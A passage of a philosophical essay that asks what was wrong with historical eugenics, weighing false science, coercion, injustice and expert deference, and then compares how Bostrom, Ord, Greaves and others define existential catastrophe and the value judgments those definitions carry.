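Muller was also the main author of the Geneticists' Manifesto. Science Service, an American news agency, had asked scientists for the most effective way to improve the world's population genetically. Muller and colleagues answered at the International Congress of Genetics in Edinburgh in August 1939, and *Nature* printed their reply that September as "Social Biology and Population Improvement". More than twenty scientists signed it, including Haldane, Julian Huxley and even Hogben.

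The 1939 "Geneticists' Manifesto" listed several conditions that had to be met before any genetic improvement. Society would have to give everyone roughly equal opportunities and remove whatever set nations and races against each other. Parents would need economic security, medical care and help with raising children, and everyone would need access to birth control. The public would also have to understand that heredity and environment both matter. Finally, people would have to agree on what to select for. The signatories suggested health, intelligence, and a temperament that favours fellow-feeling over personal success.

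This is a much kinder programme than Laughlin's, and it would have ruled out nearly every eugenic law then in force. It also answers the main scientific objection to using class as a measure of inborn ability. But the manifesto says that without equal opportunities there is no valid basis for comparing "the intrinsic worth of different individuals", which implies that equal opportunities would provide one. Equal conditions could show that one person's genes make her quicker at arithmetic than another's, but not that she is worth more or that the next generation should contain more people like her. The signatories had corrected many of the movement's factual errors and replaced some of its values, but most still thought that the right kind of society could agree on which people to breed.

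Others took up Muller's proposal after his death. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on eugenics describes the Repository for Germinal Choice, a bank created in 1978 to collect sperm from Nobel laureates and other people of great ability. Most of the laureates were reluctant to donate.

### Was false science the problem?

Many present-day writers think parents should be free to select or alter their children's genes, a position known as liberal eugenics. They have to explain how it differs from the old eugenics, and they usually cite the bad science of the earlier movement as part of the difference. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom the encyclopedia quotes, calls the earlier views of race, intelligence and genetics "hopelessly wrong". That is fair, but better science could help either side of the debate over eugenics, as Fisher's reply to Punnett had shown. Penrose later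 argued against eugenics using statistical methods that Fisher had invented.

Fisher's case makes it hard to blame ignorance. In 1948 he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked with the Nazis, in which he said that the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock", especially by eliminating "manifest defectives". Hardly anyone knew more genetics than Fisher, and by then he could have known what the Nazis had done to disabled people.

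The science behind eugenics was sometimes right. The German sterilisation law of 1933 covered Huntington's disease, a fatal brain condition, and doctors knew that each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting it. If eugenics had been wrong only because its science was false, forcibly sterilising these patients would have been acceptable. *Defending eugenics* comes close to accepting this. It grants that the evidence in *Buck v. Bell* was flimsy but calls the decision's moral foundations defensible. It reads the decision charitably, as allowing a state to sterilise people who can't make competent choices if the operation is safe and either benefits them or prevents significant harm to future people. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute that principle on moral grounds, because findings about heredity can't refute it.

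### Was coercion the problem?

*Looking into the shadow* divides the modern debate into two camps. Writers who think present reproductive technology has little in common with eugenics say that the worst features of past eugenics were coercion and policies for whole populations. Those who see more continuity point to callousness towards disabled people and other minorities, and to the drive to improve the gene pool.

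In a 2020 online discussion of Buchanan's *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), the philosopher Stephen Kershnar wrote that the moral problem with coercive eugenics "is the coercion". Governments already use incentives to encourage education and prevent accidents, and he saw no objection in principle to using them for eugenics if the benefits exceeded the costs.

But Kershnar also thought it permissible to sterilise people with severe cognitive disabilities. He argued that they can't consent to pregnancy, would be incompetent parents and might have severely disabled children. Another participant replied that sterilisation damages a healthy body, that carers should first try less drastic ways of preventing pregnancy, and that relatives might help raise a child. The exception is also worrying because eugenic laws relied heavily on it, and officials applied it to people like Carrie Buck,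 who had done well at school. A rule against coercion gives little protection if officials can avoid it by declaring somebody incompetent.

*Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that coercion was not the movement's moral core, since most eugenicists did not specifically set out to coerce anyone. Fisher's family allowances, for example, would have coerced nobody, but he designed them to produce more children of the kind he valued.

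### Was it wrong to put the population first?

Supporters of liberal eugenics say the old movement served the state or the race, while parents who use genetic tests are trying to benefit their own child. Holmes's comparison of Carrie Buck with soldiers who die for their country is a good example of the thinking these supporters dislike.

The best-known reply is *From Chance to Choice* (2000), in which the philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler conduct an "autopsy" of eugenics and conclude that "the social goal is not automatically suspect". *The problem with reproductive freedom* (Cavaliere, 2019) adds that individually reasonable decisions about having children can together change a country's pensions, labour market and economic growth, so it would be odd to rule out any public interest in them. Vaccination and conscription also involve individuals accepting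 something for the sake of others. Unless all such policies are wrong, the objection to eugenics has to be about what it imposed and on whom.

### Who paid, and who expected to benefit?

*From Chance to Choice* concludes that the main error was injustice. Eugenicists warned of a grave threat and promised a large benefit, and the book asks who would benefit and at whose expense. The poor and disabled people whose genes eugenicists did not want were segregated, sterilised and, in Germany, murdered, while wealthier and better-educated people would have enjoyed most of the supposed benefits. Labour MPs made much the same complaint about the British sterilisation bill in 1931.

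This account explains a lot, but it can't be the whole answer. A government that chose people for sterilisation by lottery, from rich and poor alike, would have shared the burden fairly and still wronged everyone it picked. According to the same account, eugenicists were also wrong about the threat of degeneration, in which case there was no benefit to share. Cavaliere traces the unfairness to an earlier mistake, in which beliefs about people's economic worth turned into beliefs about their moral worth. In her view, a fairer distribution would not have corrected that mistake.

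### Whose ideal was it?

*From Chance to Choice* also considers whether eugenicists went wrong by ignoring how much people differ over what makes a good life. The leading British eugenicists were mostly educated professionals who tended to admire the qualities of people like themselves. *A not so new eugenics* reports that liberal writers want a pluralistic eugenics in place of the old kind, which they call "perfectionist" because it pursued one ideal of what people should be like.

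Cavaliere retells Buchanan's analogy for how an ideal can look like a plain fact about people's abilities. Some friends meet to play cards. Half of them want to play bridge, and the others can manage only Go Fish, a simple children's game. If the group chooses bridge, half the players become incompetent, and if it chooses Go Fish, everybody can play but some are bored. Both halves have a legitimate interest in the choice. In the same way, whether a person counts as competent depends partly on how complicated a society chooses to make its schools, jobs and paperwork. Holmes took that level of complexity for granted when he wrote about "incompetence".

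Still, people agree about some things. Caruana (2005), in *Review of From Chance to Choice*, quotes the book's claim that there is "something unobjectionable and perhaps even morally required" in wanting to give future generations genes that might help their lives go better. Almost no parents want their child to have a painful disease. An ideal can also prevail without anyone imposing it. In India, letting parents choose for themselves did not protect girls from a widely shared prejudice. Caruana cites the book's example of sex selection there, where many couples separately used ultrasound and abortion to avoid having daughters, and left the country with a serious imbalance between the sexes.

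### Buchanan on false beliefs and experts

In 2007 Buchanan gave a different account. He thought that philosophers had misread coercive negative eugenics as a case of people abandoning individual rights for the greater good. They had concluded that the remedy was "More Kant, less Bentham!" (Immanuel Kant held that nobody may use a person merely as a means, and Jeremy Bentham wanted to maximise total happiness.) Buchanan replied that many eugenicists had kept their belief in rights. His argument runs roughly as follows:

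1. Ordinary morality allows exceptions to rights. In a catastrophic emergency, individual rights may have to give way. People may also defend themselves against a threat, and many believe that only beings with a certain moral status have full rights.
2. Eugenicists believed that these exceptions applied. They thought that hereditary decline was a public health catastrophe, that the unfit were a danger to everyone else, or that some people lacked the status that gives others their rights.
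3. These beliefs were false, but someone who held them could support forced sterilisation without giving up any ordinary moral principle.
4. Most people held them because apparent experts told them to, and respected institutions gave those experts more authority than their evidence deserved.
5. So teaching better principles is not enough to prevent such wrongs. Ethics must also study how institutions lead people to form the beliefs on which they act.

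Buchanan calls this study social moral epistemology. He doesn't want people to stop trusting experts, which would be impossible because few of us can check a geneticist's work. People defer too much when they give an expert more standing than the evidence supports, or when they trust experts on subjects outside their field. A geneticist may know how a trait is inherited but have no special knowledge of who is useful to society.

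In a later paper, *Philosophy and public policy*, Buchanan (2009) added that propagandists can exploit our moral powers as well as our ignorance. A conscientious doctor who wants to protect the public may be easier to recruit than a lazy one. He therefore wants people and institutions to develop "protective meta-virtues", habits that guard their other virtues against such misuse.

The account fits the history quite well. It helps to explain why eugenics attracted socialists, conservatives, clergy and doctors who agreed on little else, and how Holmes could speak of the country "being swamped" without asking anyone to show that it was. It also explains why Haldane and Muller, who had recognised the flaws in much of the evidence, did not support the American sterilisation programmes.

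Bad science explains less well why eugenicists still wanted to improve the human stock. Their beliefs often combined factual claims with value judgments, and such beliefs can survive the correction of their facts. Under a better system of review, scientists might have rejected Goddard's diagnoses of the dead without asking what anyone meant by the "quality" of a population.

Phil Reed, another participant in the online discussion, doubted that the false beliefs came first. He thought that overriding rights in an emergency still put the general good before the individual, and that Buchanan had shown only that eugenics was compatible with a belief in rights. Reed found only one quotation supporting the claim about self-defence, and he considered it ambiguous. Eugenicists were also so quick to see a catastrophe in the people they disliked that the catastrophe may have been an excuse. *Knowing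 what justice means and being committed to it* raises a related doubt about Buchanan's more recent work, questioning how firmly someone can grasp justice while being blind to actual injustice. Goddard's work gives these critics some support, because he explained away the children from the "bad" line who turned out normal. Contempt probably came first for some eugenicists and false belief for others, but their published arguments rarely show which.

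### Would better institutions have helped?

Kershnar's main objection is that Buchanan relies, without argument, on the premise that eugenics would have gone better if people had paid more attention to institutions. Kershnar adds that scholars already publish their arguments and let others criticise them. If Buchanan wants something different, he has to say what it is and show that it works better. If he wants only small improvements to the usual procedure, they hardly deserve a new name.

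Kershnar also asks who would decide which ideas are dangerous enough to need extra checking. Buchanan might choose claims about race and intelligence, while an opponent might choose socialism or gun control. The question is particularly awkward for the 1920s, when most leading American geneticists accepted the basic claims of eugenics. A committee of eminent scientists might well have given the extra scrutiny to critics of eugenics.

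Two cases suggest that open disagreement between experts who know different things is more useful than review by a single respected body. Nobody seriously challenged the experts at Carrie Buck's trial in Virginia, and she lost. In Britain, Alfred Tredgold and other doctors publicly disputed Fisher's figure, and the Eugenics Society dropped it. Two cases can't prove a general rule, though, and the United States and Britain differed in other ways.

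Beliefs are also hard to shift. *Epistemic Inertia and Epistemic Isolationism* (2009), a reply to Buchanan, calls this resistance epistemic inertia and gives religion as a striking example. It adds that philosophers have their own inertia, since many think it improper to apply philosophy at all. It also says that philosophers' conclusions seldom affect what anyone does. A philosopher who discovers how institutions mislead people may therefore have no way to change those institutions.

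That is a reasonable worry about Buchanan's programme, but the reply treats religious inertia as simply harmful, which the history of sterilisation does not support. The Catholic Church condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, when many secular and Protestant reformers thought science had settled the matter. Catholics who refused to defer to the experts were right about the policy, whatever one thinks of their reasons. Reforms that made people quicker to change their beliefs on expert advice would have helped the eugenicists in 1925.

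One participant in the online discussion also thought it unfair to call people unethical for believing what the best science of their day had not clearly refuted. That seems right for a newspaper reader in 1925, but it is a poor defence of Goddard, who had the counterexamples in front of him, or of Sir Bernard Mallet, who wanted mathematics that doctors would find hard to understand. In *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs*, Buchanan (2025) argues that organisations as well as individuals can deserve blame for creating conditions in which harmful ideologies spread.

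### What each diagnosis implies

False science and misplaced trust in experts explain much of how eugenics became law, because legislators and judges would have had a far weaker case without them. They don't explain the movement's aim, which Muller and others kept after rejecting most of the evidence. That aim rested on a ranking of people by worth, which eugenicists treated as something science had discovered or soon would.

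Each diagnosis implies a different kind of safeguard, and for each safeguard one can imagine a eugenic policy that it would not stop.

| Main error | Safeguard | A policy that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| False science | Independent checks of the evidence before anyone acts on it | Compulsory sterilisation of people with Huntington's disease |
| Coercion | Consent, and legal rights against the state | Extra child payments for graduates only |
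| Sacrifice of individuals | Limits on what a state may do to one person for the sake of others | Sterilisation that officials say is for the patient's own good |
| Unfair burdens | A say for the people who would bear the costs | Compulsory sterilisation by lottery, approved by a majority |
| One group's ideal | Openly stated value judgments, and freedom to live by different ones | Genetic selection by parents who all share the same prejudice |
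| Misplaced trust in experts | Open challenge from rival experts, and disclosure of their interests | A law based on the advice of honest experts who all rank people the same way |

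## What value judgments do definitions of existential catastrophe contain?

Eugenicists used words such as "fit" and "defective", which both described and judged people. The corresponding words in writing about existential risk are "potential", "desirable" and "value". They apply to humanity's whole future rather than to particular people, but using them still requires deciding what is good. In the definitions quoted below, italics mark the words that require such a judgment, including words like "drastic", which depend on a view about how much loss is too much.

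### Bostrom's definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an *adverse* outcome that would "annihilate" intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and *drastically* curtail its *potential*". He divided the possible disasters into four classes:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity", meaning descendants with abilities far beyond ours.
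- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives, but only in an extremely narrow band of what is possible and *desirable*.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses all or nearly all of the things we *value*.

A crunch is a disaster only if posthumanity is worth having. Bostrom's examples include "dysgenic" pressures, which he expected to work too slowly to matter, and a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and permanently stops technological progress. A member of such a movement might accept every fact in his description and call the outcome a success.

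Bostrom wrote that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, he pointed out, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would probably be an existential disaster, because nearly all of those people would have died first. He called this a profound problem and did not try to solve it.

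In 2013, in a paper called *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom revised the definition. An existential risk now threatened either "the *premature* extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "the permanent and *drastic* destruction of its *potential* for *desirable* future development". The paper also had four new classes, which Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, set out roughly as follows:

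1. Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or stops progressing.
3. Humanity reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably *flawed* way.
4. Humanity reaches technological maturity, but something ruins its prospects before it can fulfil its *potential*.

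Technological maturity means roughly the highest level of "economic productivity and control over nature" that anyone could feasibly achieve. An engineer might be able to tell whether a society had reached it, but deciding whether stopping short is a catastrophe requires a value judgment. One defense of Bostrom's choice is that more technology gives people more options, including living simply. But people who prize a settled way of life may not see the extra options as a gain, since somebody will probably take them.

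### Expected value and potential

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) considered a case in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Because the loss may not be permanent, it is unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as any event that brings about "the loss of a *large* fraction of expected *value*".

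The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. When the regime takes over, expected value falls from 100 to 1, which is a catastrophe. If the rulers later make escape impossible, it falls from 1 to 0, which is a second catastrophe under the definition because it eliminates all the remaining expected value.

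In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to defining existential risks by potential, as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm *potential*". He excluded new dark ages from which humanity would recover. He listed three ways to lose that potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in "a *terrible* form, with little or no *value*". According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he deliberately did not define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. He also left the threshold for existential catastrophe vague, requiring only that very little potential remains.

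*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) uses almost no evaluative words in its definition of existential catastrophe. For the paper's purposes, the term means any event in the near future that would "*drastically* reduce the future population size of human-originating civilization". A demographer could apply most of this definition, but it doesn't explain why the number of people matters.

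In 2023 Greaves surveyed these options and leaned towards a refined version of expected value, with extinction as the yardstick. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)).

Here V is the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) is its expected value if the event happens, and V(X) is its expected value if humanity immediately but painlessly dies out. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if the loss it causes is more than a fraction α of the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests that α could be 90 per cent but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. If the future is worth 100 and extinction 0, an event that reduces the value to 30 is a catastrophe when α is 50 per cent but not when it is 90 per cent. The probabilities used to calculate expected value depend on the evidence a person has, so two people may also disagree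 because they know different things.

### Five futures

The table applies these definitions to five futures. The 2015 and 2023 definitions share a column because they give the same answers here.

| Future | 2002: potential | 2013: desirable development | 2015 and 2023: expected value | 2020: long-term potential | 2020: population size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with no successors | Yes | Yes, if premature | Yes, if the future would have been good | Yes | Yes |
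| A fair, sustainable, low-technology society that lasts a billion years | Yes | Yes | Depends on what is valuable | Depends on what our potential is | Yes, if more technology would have meant far more people |
| A permanent world dictatorship | Yes, if it rules out most of what is desirable | Yes, if it rules out most of what is desirable | Yes, if life under it has little value | Yes, if life under it has little value | Only if it greatly reduces the population |
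| Posthuman or artificial descendants replace humans | Only if their world lacks most of what is desirable | Only if their world lacks most of what is desirable | Depends on the value of their lives | Depends on whether they can fulfil our potential | No, if they are numerous and can feel |
| A war kills half of humanity, which then fully recovers | No | No | No, unless recovery had been unlikely | No | No |

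The war would kill about four billion people, yet it is clearly not an existential catastrophe under most of the definitions, because they measure loss across the whole future. Bostrom calls a disaster from which humanity can recover "endurable", and he stressed that this does not mean acceptable. Under the expected-value definition, the war would count as an existential catastrophe at the time it ended if civilisation then seemed unlikely to recover. The recovery would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an enormous gain in expected value.

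Cremer and Kemp challenge Bostrom's definition with the example of a low-technology society whose people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years. His definition puts this society in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone, and they suspect that many people would reject the idea that the two outcomes are morally equivalent. That is slightly unfair, since two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad, as fraud and murder are both crimes. But Bostrom also used the category to set priorities. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, describe his "Maxipok" principle as making the reduction of existential risk the overwhelming focus for anyone who wants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Someone who follows it has as much reason to prevent the billion peaceful years as to prevent the war.

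In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord says that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, permanently giving up further technology would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody noticed any harm. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The comparison is helpful where the missing technology would have cured diseases that people go on dying from. It is less helpful where people have what they want, because an uneducated child grows up at a disadvantage among educated adults, but the members of a society that gave up further technology would have nobody to fall behind.

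The definitions also differ over who has to survive. Bostrom's covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the survival of machines that think but feel nothing could prevent its "annihilation", although their world might still lack everything desirable. Greaves would add the word "sentient". Ord writes about humanity, but according to the online essay *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. He also mentions a world where we replace ourselves with unfeeling machines as a possible dystopia. Many people would object even to happy and intelligent successors, because they care about human beings in particular. They could include that attachment in the "value" of the 2015 definition, while someone who thinks species membership is morally irrelevant would leave it out.

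The dictatorship is the least controversial of the three futures in which somebody survives under changed conditions, but it is also the one that a definition based only on the number of people could leave out, because a regime could rule a trillion miserable subjects. Avoiding value judgments in the definition may therefore exclude a future that almost everybody fears.

### The same event on two scales

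Suppose that technology stops advancing for good. People stay on one planet, so far fewer of them ever live, but their lives go nearly as well as they would have otherwise. The figures here are invented:

| | Technology advances | Technology stagnates |
|---|---|---|
| Future people | 1,800 billion | 100 billion |
| Average well-being per person | 10 | 9 |
| Total well-being | 18,000 billion | 900 billion |
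| Total well-being, scaled to 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Well-being per person, scaled to 100 | 100 | 90 |

Measured by total well-being, stagnation destroys 95 per cent of the future's value. If extinction scores zero, that is an existential catastrophe even under Greaves's stricter threshold of 90 per cent. Measured by quality of life per person, stagnation destroys 10 per cent, far below a threshold of 50 per cent. Two researchers could agree on every number in the first three rows and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred, and more data about technology or population would not resolve the disagreement.

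Giving extinction a score of zero is awkward on the second scale, because there is no average if nobody lives. Average utilitarianism, the theory that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being, avoids this problem by counting everyone who ever lives, including the dead. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with an average well-being of 2, and ignore those alive now. The average stays at 2 if humanity dies out, but rises to about 9.6 if technology advances and to 5.5 if technology stagnates. The loss from stagnation is then 54 per cent of the loss from extinction, which exceeds a threshold of 50 per cent but not one of 90.

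Tarsney and Thomas show that the two theories agree even more closely as the number of other beings grows. They estimate, on conservative assumptions, that the "background population", whose lives our choices do not affect, includes about 6.6 billion billion mammals. If those animals also had an average well-being of 2, the loss from stagnation would be about 95 per cent of the loss from extinction, almost the same as by total well-being. Each future person barely changes the average across so large a population, so eighteen times as many people change it by roughly eighteen times as much.

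This surprising result weakens the idea that only people who add up well-being have reason to value a large population. But someone who cares about how well future people live may see no reason why mammals that have already died should affect that judgment. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we should want to make the world as a whole better, not just the part we can still influence. That is a good reply to an average utilitarian, but it has much less force against someone who never wanted to average over the whole world.

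People who measure the future's value on the same scale can still disagree about how large a loss counts as an existential catastrophe. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website that many longtermists use, one participant understood another to be saying that losing 10 per cent of the future's value was an existential catastrophe, and replied that some longtermists might consider keeping 90 per cent "basically an existential win".

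MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that many possible futures probably lie between close to worthless and close to the best, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources and use them in better and worse ways. If they are right, the threshold matters, because small differences in value will put some of these futures on one side of it and some on the other. They also argue that people could do a great deal of good without preventing any existential catastrophe, for example by influencing which values and institutions become permanent.

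### Cremer and Kemp's objections

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working at centres in Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risks, so their criticism came from inside the field. They argue that the most influential definitions belong to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines a strong form of longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism is the view that it is good to explore ways of living beyond present human biological limits. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, including that of people not yet born.

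Few people seem to hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that these figures don't show the views are wrong. Researchers in the field don't all share the views, since Beard and Torres distinguish several "waves" of research partly by their definitions and motivating values.

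Cremer and Kemp direct their charge of hidden values mainly at the newer, more abstract definitions. They give Bostrom some credit because his commitment to technological maturity is visible, so readers can reject it. They point out that Ord, whose term "potential" sounds neutral, dwells admiringly on expansion into space in his book and treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe. They ask why agriculture, cities or states should bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not think these things do.

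Ord's wording supports this complaint. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he says a permanent collapse would leave room for "some very minor types of flourishing". That is a severe judgment on the way humans lived for most of their history. He could reply that foragers can't deflect an asteroid, so they would probably die out sooner. This is a strong argument for anyone who wants humanity to last, but it concerns extinction and does not show that foragers flourish only in minor ways.

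Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions are too ambiguous for researchers to repeat one another's risk assessments. Nobody has said how severe a loss must be, how likely it must be to last, or how probable the event must be before it counts as an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp report that the confusion has spread to the public, with the media repeatedly presenting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. *Sequence summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the term itself, because a civilisation could survive until the end of the universe and still count as having suffered an "existential" catastrophe if it had less well-being than we had imagined.

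Removing the evaluative words from a definition would make it easier to apply but would not remove the value judgment. Greaves explains that a writer who replaces evaluative language with a description has to rely on their own beliefs about which events are bad. For example, an expected-value definition would include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century and tortures them all, even if everything returns to normal by 2200. Greaves considers requiring permanence, which would exclude this unrealistic case and focus attention on more likely ones. Although "permanent" is a descriptive word, the reason for adding it is a view about what deserves attention.

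### Do different moral views condemn the same futures?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have a partial answer to the charge of hidden values. By "value" they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", so people with different values can use the same definition. This is a sensible way to define the term, but it leaves whoever applies the definition to supply the values. A researcher who says that a halt in technology would be an existential catastrophe has done so, and readers need to know which values the researcher used.

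The value judgment that a definition leaves open often makes little difference to what counts as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the definitions they discuss usually agree about whether something is an existential risk. Bostrom thought that some futures would be "shrieks", one of his categories of existential risk, on most reasonable views of what is desirable. People don't need to be transhumanists or total utilitarians to care about the main dangers. For example, a woman might want eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, but give each future person only 1 per cent of the weight she gives to someone alive now. If people live for eighty years, ten trillion people will live in that time. Together they would matter as much to her as 100 billion living people, more than twelve times the present population.

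She would want to prevent extinction and a brutal, permanent dictatorship as much as Bostrom would. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this. They say almost nobody would want to live in certain futures, such as a nuclear winter. They suggest that researchers could start with dystopias that most theories of value condemn, and keep the study of risks separate from the ethics where possible.

The reply does not cover the low-technology society or the replacement of humans. The woman in the example would be content with the first and horrified by the second, and a transhumanist might feel the reverse. People who agree about the central cases can also disagree about what to do about them. Cremer and Kemp point out that people who see our potential in overcoming biological limits regard slowing technological progress as a risk, while others see a risk in speeding it up. Ord hopes to postpone some of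 these disagreements by making humanity safe first and holding a "long reflection" afterwards, but people who haven't decided what their potential is will find it hard to say which events would destroy it.

### Why extinction attracts wider agreement

Extinction avoids several of these problems. Whether any humans are left is a factual question, and no one has to decide how much loss is enough to count as a catastrophe. A sudden extinction would also kill everybody now alive, which is terrible on almost any moral view, including views that give future people no weight. And it would rule out every human future, including the very different ones that a Catholic, a socialist and a transhumanist may want.

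People may agree that extinction is bad but disagree about why. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, rather than because it would prevent billions of births. Others think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, without believing that more people would always make the world better. These differences affect how much people should sacrifice to prevent extinction. Extinction is a little worse than a war that kills nearly everyone if the harm falls only on those alive at the time, but vastly worse if the loss includes trillions of good lives.

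Voluntary extinction shows more clearly that people can object to extinction for different reasons. Suppose that everyone decides to have no children, and that the last generation lives comfortably to old age. Nobody dies early, and perhaps nobody suffers much. A total utilitarian who expects the future to be good would still call this an immense loss, but someone who objected only to death and trauma would have little to object to. In 2002, Bostrom discussed a similar case, a movement that hopes people will stop reproducing. He wrote that if it were better not to exist, such an ending would not be a disaster, and he acknowledged that his definition of a "bang" assumes it is not worse to be alive.

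Greaves gives three grounds on which people dispute that assumption or its importance:

- On some "person-affecting" views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not around to be worse off, so it is unclear how bad it would be to prevent their lives.
- Some views give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. A future with enough suffering in it could then be worse than no future, even if most people were happy.
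- Some people think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better if we died out early, even by the standards of total utilitarianism.

Each of these positions has serious critics, and most people probably reject the conclusion that extinction would be good. But the disagreement affects Greaves's definition, which compares the loss an event causes with the loss extinction would cause. Suppose someone believes that the future is worth −20, because it contains more suffering than happiness, and that extinction is worth 0. Extinction would then cause a loss of −20, and with α at 50 per cent, any event that causes a loss greater than −10 would count as an existential catastrophe. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, so every trivial event would count and extinction would not.

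Greaves recognises that the definition works only if extinction would be enormously bad, and that people who deny this need a different benchmark. They may still want the concept, since they can fear a permanent totalitarian regime as much as anyone. For those who deny it because humans harm animals, Greaves suggests measuring a catastrophe against the value of human lives alone.

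## Can anyone describe a desirable long-term future without taking sides?

Ord's and Greaves's definitions don't specify what makes a future valuable, so whoever uses them has to supply a view. Some writers describe the good future. Ord would rather make humanity safe first and let later generations decide what to do with that safety. A more cautious approach is to name only the futures that nearly everybody would reject.

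### Describing the good future

Total utilitarians and transhumanists describe the grandest futures. Bostrom, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, estimated that our descendants could run about 10³⁸ simulated conscious beings per century if they turned the matter in our supercluster of galaxies into computers. A total utilitarian who thinks that simulated beings can be happy will find nearly all of the future's value in those simulated lives. Transhumanists hope for better lives as well as more of them, with far longer lifespans, greater intelligence and a greater capacity for pleasure.

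Cremer and Kemp object that purpose, virtue, love and justice have no central place in such futures. This is slightly unfair to Ord, who opens his book with the hope that humanity will end disease, poverty and injustice forever, as well as explore billions of worlds. In a passage reprinted as *The Long Reflection* (Ord, 2020), he wants a "truly just and humane" society and counts the treatment of farm animals among the injustices to end.

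Some critics reject treating justice as one value among many. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, argues that nobody can recognise an injustice by adding up well-being from a detached point of view, because injustices consist of relations between groups with a particular history. The essay therefore dismisses as empty the question of whether extra happy people make the world better. But a government can't spend the same money on both tracking asteroids and reparations, so officials will have to compare the two somehow, even if they don't do it by adding up well-being.

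The same essay quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who gives more attention to people alive now. He argues that helping people out of poverty and into school is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-term future, and is worth doing even if it doesn't. Someone who cares most about virtue might want a future in which people still need courage and loyalty, which they might seldom need if they had unlimited pleasure and faced no dangers.

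People who want human beings to continue much as they are disagree most sharply with transhumanists. Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson, in *This time is always different*, calls the AIs we make "our descendants" rather than our rivals. To people who value continuity, a world of posthumans or machines would mean the end of humanity, however happy its inhabitants were.

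People who share a moral theory can still disagree about which future is desirable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the research group's Better Futures series, points out that two people who both want as much happiness as possible may disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The essay also applies total utilitarianism to the move to smaller families. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have more than a billion people. By total utilitarian standards, the move has therefore arguably caused an enormous loss of well-being, a conclusion that would surprise most people who chose a small family.

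### Keeping the options open

Ord's plan for humanity, quoted at length in the online essay *What is existential security*, has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then holds a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best. It sets about achieving its potential only after that reflection.

Low risk is not enough for existential security if the risk never falls any further. At 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving every century would be

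(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

The risks in this series add up to only 10 per cent, however long it continues, so humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says the long reflection would then seek "a final answer" to the question of which future is best. If moral questions have no true answer, he would accept whatever people would agree on after an ideal process of reflection. If they would never agree, he wants the best available compromise between the remaining views. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this reflection before anyone makes major irreversible changes.

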